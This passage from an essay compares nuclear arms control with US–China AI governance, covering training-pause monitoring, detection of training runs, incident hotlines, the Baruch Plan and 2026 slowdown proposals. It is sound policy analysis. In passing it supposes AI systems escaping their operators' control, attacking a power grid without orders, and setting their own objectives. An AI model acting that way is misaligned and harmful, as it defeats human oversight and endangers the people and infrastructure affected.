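Here *w* is the catch-up time in months and *m* is the intensity of monitoring, the average number of detections a month if a country is cheating. Gan assumes that keeping the agreement is worth 2.5 to each country, cheating undetected 3.2, and an open race 1. If its rival detects the cheating in time, the cheater ends up in the race. A country therefore gains nothing on average by cheating if the chance of detection in time is at least 32%, because 0.32 × 1 + 0.68 × 3.2 is about 2.5, the value of keeping the agreement.

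Monitoring also lowers each country's payoff, by an amount Gan sets at 27*m*. The agreement is worth 1.5 more than a race, so neither country will accept an *m* above 1.5 ÷ 27, or about 0.056. At that intensity, inspectors need 6.9 months to have a 32% chance of detecting a violation. The follower's catch-up time drops below 6.9 months about 19 months into the pause. From then on, monitoring strong enough to deter cheating lowers each country's payoff by more than the agreement raises it.

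Gan chose these values for illustration, so the 19 months is not a forecast. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the period to almost 32 months, while doubling the speed of compute growth shortens it to 11. Deterrence in the model is weaker than the word suggests, since a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time.

The general point does not depend on the exact numbers. The warning time that the 2015 Iran deal provided would also have shrunk. In Gan's model, the catch-up time stops shrinking if compute stops growing. An agreement that limited training would therefore last longer if it also limited chip production. Two of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would limit it.

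### Does AI have anything like a test explosion?

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) observes that nuclear verification relies on physical measurements that trained experts can confirm independently. A nuclear test, for example, shakes the ground and may release radioactive gas. A large AI training run uses a lot of electricity and gives off heat, but so does a data centre answering customers' questions or modelling the climate. Researchers also have no comparable way to show that an AI system is dangerous before it does harm.

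Software can recognise AI training from patterns of power use and network traffic. Ansari reports 95% accuracy in one set of experiments, but nobody has systematically tested the method against owners who disguise their work. If the software wrongly flagged even 5% of honest sites, checking 1,000 of them would produce 50 false accusations.

Another approach is to make forbidden training physically difficult. The draft superintelligence treaty would allow inspectors to limit the speed of connections between chips, so that the chips could still serve customers but would struggle to train a large model together. This would make permitted uses easier to distinguish from forbidden ones. But developers are learning to train over slow connections. According to Ansari, start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion weights across continents over ordinary internet links, though the leading models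 are much larger.

A ban on some kinds of AI research would resemble a nuclear test ban insofar as test bans slow the design of new weapons. Scher lists 28 measures that could help enforce such a research ban, including rewards for whistleblowers and permanent auditors inside AI companies. The American nuclear regulator has similarly kept resident inspectors at every US nuclear power plant since 1978. Scher also suggests short-notice searches like those in the Chemical Weapons Convention, although no member has yet used its right to request one.

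By a rough estimate, only tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance leading AI systems, so investigators would know whom to watch. That advantage will shrink as AI systems do more of the research, because a secret project with few human staff would have few potential whistleblowers. But governments could monitor AI systems that do research much more closely than human researchers, without violating anyone's privacy.

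### Incident reports and crisis channels

Channels for sharing information avoid most of these problems, because nobody has to prove what a chip has computed. Fujimoto and Benz suggest that the time may not be right for formal AI limits and point to confidence-building measures, which reduce risk through openness and cooperation. Several nuclear agreements could serve as models, though some would transfer better than others.

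A hotline for AI emergencies would need no verification. Suppose a government's AI system attacked another country's power grid without orders. The attack would look deliberate, and the government would have a strong reason to explain what had happened and help stop it. The victim might not believe the explanation, but could check it against its own evidence. Existing hotlines could carry such messages if each side had technical staff ready to interpret them.

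An agreement on reporting AI incidents could be modeled on the 1971 agreement on nuclear accidents and cover systems that escape their operators' control or interfere with military warning networks. Governments would be most likely to report incidents that the other side was about to notice. They would be less willing to report a failure inside a laboratory, because the report might reveal a weakness or how advanced their systems were.

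Advance notice of large training runs would be less useful than notice of missile launches. A government can watch for a launch, but it could not check whether a notice about a training run was accurate or whether the sender had left out other runs. Such notices might still help officials learn what normal activity looks like, but they would need some of the same monitoring as a limit on training runs.

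The annual meetings under the Incidents at Sea Agreement may be a better model. At similar meetings, AI specialists from both sides could review incidents between military drones or automated cyber defences without showing each other their software. These meetings would work only if both sides wanted fewer incidents. China has preferred some uncertainty around American surveillance flights, and it might feel the same about American drones.

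## Whether the nuclear record argues for AI agreements

The nuclear record supports small agreements on AI between the United States and China. It gives little reason to expect either country to hand the technology to an international authority. American officials proposed such an authority for nuclear energy in 1946, and the plan failed within seven months. The most worrying part of the record is that eighteen years passed between Hiroshima and the first of the main nuclear agreements. Governments may not have that long to reach agreements on AI.

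### The case for optimism

Kissinger and Allison (2023), in *The Path to AI Arms Control*, argue that rivals can restrain themselves while they compete, as the two nuclear superpowers did. The superpowers informally agreed not to interfere with each other's surveillance, and they banned atmospheric tests to protect their own citizens from fallout. They also told each other how they kept their weapons secure, because each had reason to fear that thieves or terrorists might get hold of the other's.

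Kissinger and Allison wanted the American and Chinese presidents to first discuss privately how each saw the dangers of AI, then take advice from a group of scientists. They rejected a six-month pause and a world body to control AI because both would require leading states to give up sovereignty, as failed nuclear proposals had. They say no great power has ever forgone a new technology it feared a rival might use against it. That may be true of countries acting alone, but under the ABM Treaty, which Kissinger helped to negotiate, both superpowers gave up nationwide missile defences for 30 years.

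In a 2019 article on military AI, Matthijs Maas drew attention to norms and the networks of experts who help governments design them. McNamara (2024), in *Nuclear Arms Control Policies and Safety in Artificial Intelligence*, develops both ideas and adds GRIT, a Cold War strategy in which one government takes a voluntary step and keeps urging its rivals to match it. The closest nuclear example is probably Gorbachev's response to Bush's cuts in 1991, though both leaders were giving up weapons that had lost much of their purpose. McNamara thinks the European Union is most likely to try this with AI, because it trails the leaders and cares less about military advantage. But if a region that is already behind slows down, the leaders have little reason to follow.

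The absence of nuclear war since 1945 is only weak evidence that any agreement prevented one, so optimists claim too much when they credit agreements with the long peace between nuclear powers. The evidence better supports the narrower claim that rivals can agree on measures that make both of them safer and require little sacrifice from either.

### The Baruch Plan

Pessimists usually start with the failure to control nuclear energy before the arms race began. In 1944 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged Churchill and Roosevelt to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb project and open talks. Bohr thought he had made an impression on Roosevelt when they met, but according to *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), the meeting mainly made the president wonder whether Bohr was a security risk.

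After Hiroshima, international control soon became American policy. In December 1945 the Soviet Union agreed to a United Nations commission on atomic energy, but insisted that on security matters the commission answer to the Security Council, where Moscow had a veto. The State Department then asked a group that included Robert Oppenheimer, the leading physicist of the American bomb project, to work out a plan.

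The group's answer, the Acheson–Lilienthal report of March 1946, assumed that inspections alone would not be enough. It proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would own the world's uranium and run every plant that could make bomb material. Any such plant outside the Authority's control would be a violation, so inspectors would not have to guess why a government was running it. The Authority would also spread its plants among several countries, so that no country would be far ahead if the system collapsed.

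President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan, largely because Congress trusted him. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for other people's work and changed the plan. He left mining and refining to private companies and demanded guaranteed punishment for violators, with no veto to protect them. In his speech, *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he defended the demand by pointing out how little warning there might be. A country starting from nothing might need several years to build a bomb, but one that seized an Authority plant might need only 12 months.

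Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, presented a rival plan:

| | American plan, 14 June 1946 | Soviet plan, 19 June 1946 |
|---|---|---|
| First step | International controls, beginning with a survey of uranium | A ban on nuclear weapons |
| Existing bombs, all American | Disposal after the controls were working | Destruction within three months |
| Dangerous plants | Under the international authority | Under national governments |
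| Punishment | Agreed penalties, with no veto | Each country's own laws, with the veto kept |

Each side's plan required the other to take the first big risk. The survey in the American plan would have revealed Soviet uranium supplies while the United States still had its bombs, and Washington could then have abandoned the process. Henry Wallace, the US commerce secretary, complained that the Soviet Union had only two things to bargain with, the secrecy of its research and of its uranium, and that Baruch wanted it to give up both at the start. Gromyko's plan would have disarmed the United States before anyone could check what the Soviet Union was building.

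Neither side changed its position much in the next six months. The Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control* recounts that a Soviet diplomat privately told one of Baruch's aides that his country wanted to pursue its policies "without any interference or control from the outside". In November, Stalin approved a public call for international inspection, according to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*. The call may have been mostly for show, since a Soviet adviser had warned that Moscow appeared to oppose any verification, and in August 1945 Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb.

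At the end of December, ten of the commission's twelve members voted for its report, which included Baruch's proposals. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan went no further because the Soviet Union could veto it in the Security Council. The Soviet Union first tested a nuclear weapon in August 1949.

### Could a better plan have worked?

Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that better diplomacy would probably not have saved the plan, because it faced too many obstacles. Stalin wanted his own bomb, and Gromyko said 40 years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given it up. The United States was sending its soldiers home and relied on the bomb to deter the Soviet army in Europe. Inspections thorough enough to satisfy Washington would also have shown it which Soviet sites to attack, the conflict between transparency and security that Coe and Vaynman describe.

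American officials also thought they had plenty of time. General Leslie Groves, who had run the bomb project, usually predicted that the Soviet Union would need 20 years to build a bomb, but it needed less than four. His confidence depended partly on a secret American effort to buy up the world's best uranium. He would not discuss that effort, so few people could challenge his forecast. Two of the government's science advisers had warned in 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years.

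Much of the public argument was about the veto, which probably mattered little. Wallace and others pointed out that if a country broke the treaty, the rest could respond however they liked, even by going to war, without a Security Council vote. Baruch had told the American public that removing the veto was essential, which made it hard for him to compromise.

American support for the plan was also weak. Scientists helped make it official policy, but in 1946 they put more effort into a separate domestic fight over civilian control of nuclear energy. News of a Soviet spy ring that February turned many Americans against cooperation. By mid-1947 even Oppenheimer wanted the United States to withdraw from the talks. Experts got a radical plan onto the agenda, but they could not keep politicians committed to it.

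Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) at RAND, an American research organisation, put more weight on fairness. According to Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, they argue that Soviet leaders saw the plan as an attempt to lock in American dominance. They attribute the later success of the Non-Proliferation Treaty to the superpowers having become vulnerable to each other and both wanting to stop the bomb from spreading. They doubt that a broad AI agreement is possible until the major powers agree on what stability would mean for AI. The comparison is useful, although the Non-Proliferation Treaty was also unequal. It favoured five countries over everyone else, but it treated the two superpowers, which had to enforce it, alike.

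The Baruch Plan is a single case, and it required far more than any later nuclear agreement. It is strong evidence against asking a country that is behind to open its laboratories while the leader keeps its advantage, but it provides little evidence about whether rivals would accept a hotline.

### How long agreement took

The long delay before the later agreements is a more serious problem for AI. The superpowers first limited their missile launchers in 1972, 27 years after Hiroshima, when they had already built tens of thousands of warheads. They did not agree to destroy a class of missiles until 1987.

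The build-up may even have been necessary for agreement. Kissinger and Allison thought the superpowers learned restraint once neither could attack without inviting its own destruction. If so, governments that want to limit AI early would be trying to do what the United States and the Soviet Union failed to do in 1946. Kissinger and Allison wanted restraints in place before AI systems begin to set their own objectives. In 2023 they wrote that some experts expected AI to do so within five years.

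The superpowers took much longer to decide they wanted agreements than to draft them. They signed both the hotline agreement and the test ban within a year of the Cuban Missile Crisis. A serious AI accident might create the same urgency, but waiting for one would be reckless, since the Cuban crisis could easily have ended in war.

### Critics of the comparison

Some critics think nuclear history is the wrong guide altogether. Horowitz and Kahn (2025), in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, argue that the comparison inflates expectations and distracts from practical rules for particular industries. They point out that a country either has nuclear weapons or does not, and that even a crude weapon changes how other countries treat it. The value of AI, by contrast, increases by degrees. AI also has uses throughout the economy, so a limit on it would cost much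 more than a limit on missiles.

Other critics doubt that the danger is comparable. McNamara cites two researchers at Chatham House, a British think tank, who see little hard evidence that AI threatens human survival and worry more about failures in infrastructure that depends on AI. By 1946 people had seen what the bomb did to two cities, while warnings about advanced AI rely much more on theory and on tests of systems that have not yet caused a catastrophe.

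These objections apply to some kinds of AI more than others. Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, suggests that a nuclear-style system may suit AI that could cause broad harm, needs substantial resources and depends on physical equipment that governments can monitor. AI that poses little risk could have rules more like the internet's. The governance of genetic engineering may be a better model for AI that is dangerous but easy to obtain. The largest training runs fit the conditions for a nuclear-style system fairly well, at least for now, but a finished model that anyone can copy does not.

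Hatz reviewed 43 studies that draw on nuclear history for AI and found that the comparison can help even where the technologies differ. Researchers can use it to borrow concepts such as deterrence, learn which approaches failed, and discuss ambitious ideas more easily. For example, Hendrycks and colleagues adapted mutual assured destruction into "mutual assured AI malfunction", in which the threat of sabotage by rivals deters countries from seeking dominance through superintelligence.

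The review is better evidence of how researchers use the comparison than of whether it leads to good policy. Hatz included only studies that engaged with a nuclear case or theory and made recommendations for AI, which would leave out many people who think the comparison is pointless. Familiar concepts such as mutual assured destruction can also mislead. It worked through weapons that could survive an attack, whereas a threat to sabotage data centres works only if they are vulnerable, so the threat may give their owner a reason to hide them or strike first.

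### Five comparisons

| | Nuclear weapons in 1946 | Nuclear weapons from 1963 to 1972 | AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | One year after Hiroshima | 18 to 27 years after Hiroshima | Four years after ChatGPT |
| Main rivals | One country with the bomb and one trying to build it | Two countries with large arsenals | Two leading countries, both with advanced AI |
| View of the danger | Widespread public fear, but little sign of it in Stalin | Fear on both sides after the Cuban crisis | Disputed within and between countries |
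| Developers | Governments | Governments | Mostly private companies |
| Value of winning | High, as American officials saw it | Lower, since neither side could safely attack | Unknown, with no obvious limit |

The small number of rivals supports the optimists' case. Two governments could start an agreement, and unlike in 1946, both already have something to trade. They would still have to worry about other countries copying their AI models.

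A visible danger does less to bring about agreement than critics of the comparison suggest. The destruction of Hiroshima and Nagasaki did not produce an agreement in 1946, and Zaidi and Dafoe find little sign that Stalin feared the bomb or an arms race. In 1963, it mattered more that Kennedy and Khrushchev had just come close to war themselves. Trump and Xi now disagree about AI, at least in public. According to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026), Trump has repeatedly dismissed the idea that AI could threaten humanity, while Xi says it must develop under human control.

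Private development of AI makes an agreement harder to keep, because each government must first control its own companies. But it also lets some restraint begin within a country, without waiting for a treaty. AI companies can ask their own legislatures for rules that would slow development, whereas no private company in 1946 could have slowed the American bomb programme by asking Congress for rules.

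The strongest reason for pessimism about AI agreements is the value of winning the AI race. Once a country can retaliate after any attack, more warheads add little, but Zaidi and Dafoe see no similar point at which better AI stops being useful. The National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP) describes the United States as publicly committed to winning. Groves's mistake about how long the American nuclear lead would last should make American officials cautious about how long an AI lead would last.

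Horowitz and Kahn describe AI's value as gradual, which could make limits on it easier in one respect. If a slightly better model brings only a slight advantage, a small violation matters less, and an agreement can tolerate weaker monitoring. This would stop being true if a small lead let one country's AI systems improve themselves much faster than its rival's.

### Proposals to slow AI development in 2026

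On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the work of building their successors. The nuclear record supports starting with such tools, because the superpowers limited missile launchers only after they could count each other's by satellite.

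In September, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, called for a slowdown, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind backed the call. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei proposed an American law for the leading developers. It would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the companies and let the government block risky training. A company would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause.

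Amodei's plan does not need a rival's consent, so it avoids the main problem that caused Baruch's to fail. Its weakness is that a rival might not slow down. If American companies were six months ahead and Chinese companies did not wait, each 90-day delay could erase up to half of that lead. The rules would therefore be easier to sustain if China adopted similar ones, though the testing requirements could be worthwhile either way.

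Axios reported that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that companies would shape the rules to suit themselves. The worry is reasonable, since large companies can afford testing and resident evaluators more easily than newcomers can. But the rules would mostly bind the companies now in the lead, and a proposal can serve its backers' interests and still reduce risk. The superpowers promoted the Non-Proliferation Treaty partly to protect their own position, and it probably slowed the spread of nuclear weapons.

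### The American–Chinese incident channel

Trump and Xi met in Washington in late September 2026. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, note that the summit produced no formal AI agreement, although American officials had announced plans for an incident line beforehand. The two governments then said they would set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and hold a regular dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits. They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026).

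The governments do not quite agree on what to call the subject. Stan (2026) reports in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the presidents settled on "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. But the official Chinese statement quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) refers simply to AI. The difference is probably harmless unless officials take "super intelligence" to mean only systems far more capable than today's.

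The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said on 10 November that the dialogue would cover how to assess advanced models before companies release them and how to keep humans in control. EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026) reported that the channel would carry rapid warnings about serious incidents. None of this requires the two countries to limit what they build, so the talks resemble the negotiations over the hotline more than those over the Baruch Plan.

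A week later, two days before the leaders met again in Shenzhen, public statements still did not say who would staff the channel or what would happen after a warning, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). These details could decide whether the channel works, since the existing leaders' hotline was little help after the Hainan collision in 2001.
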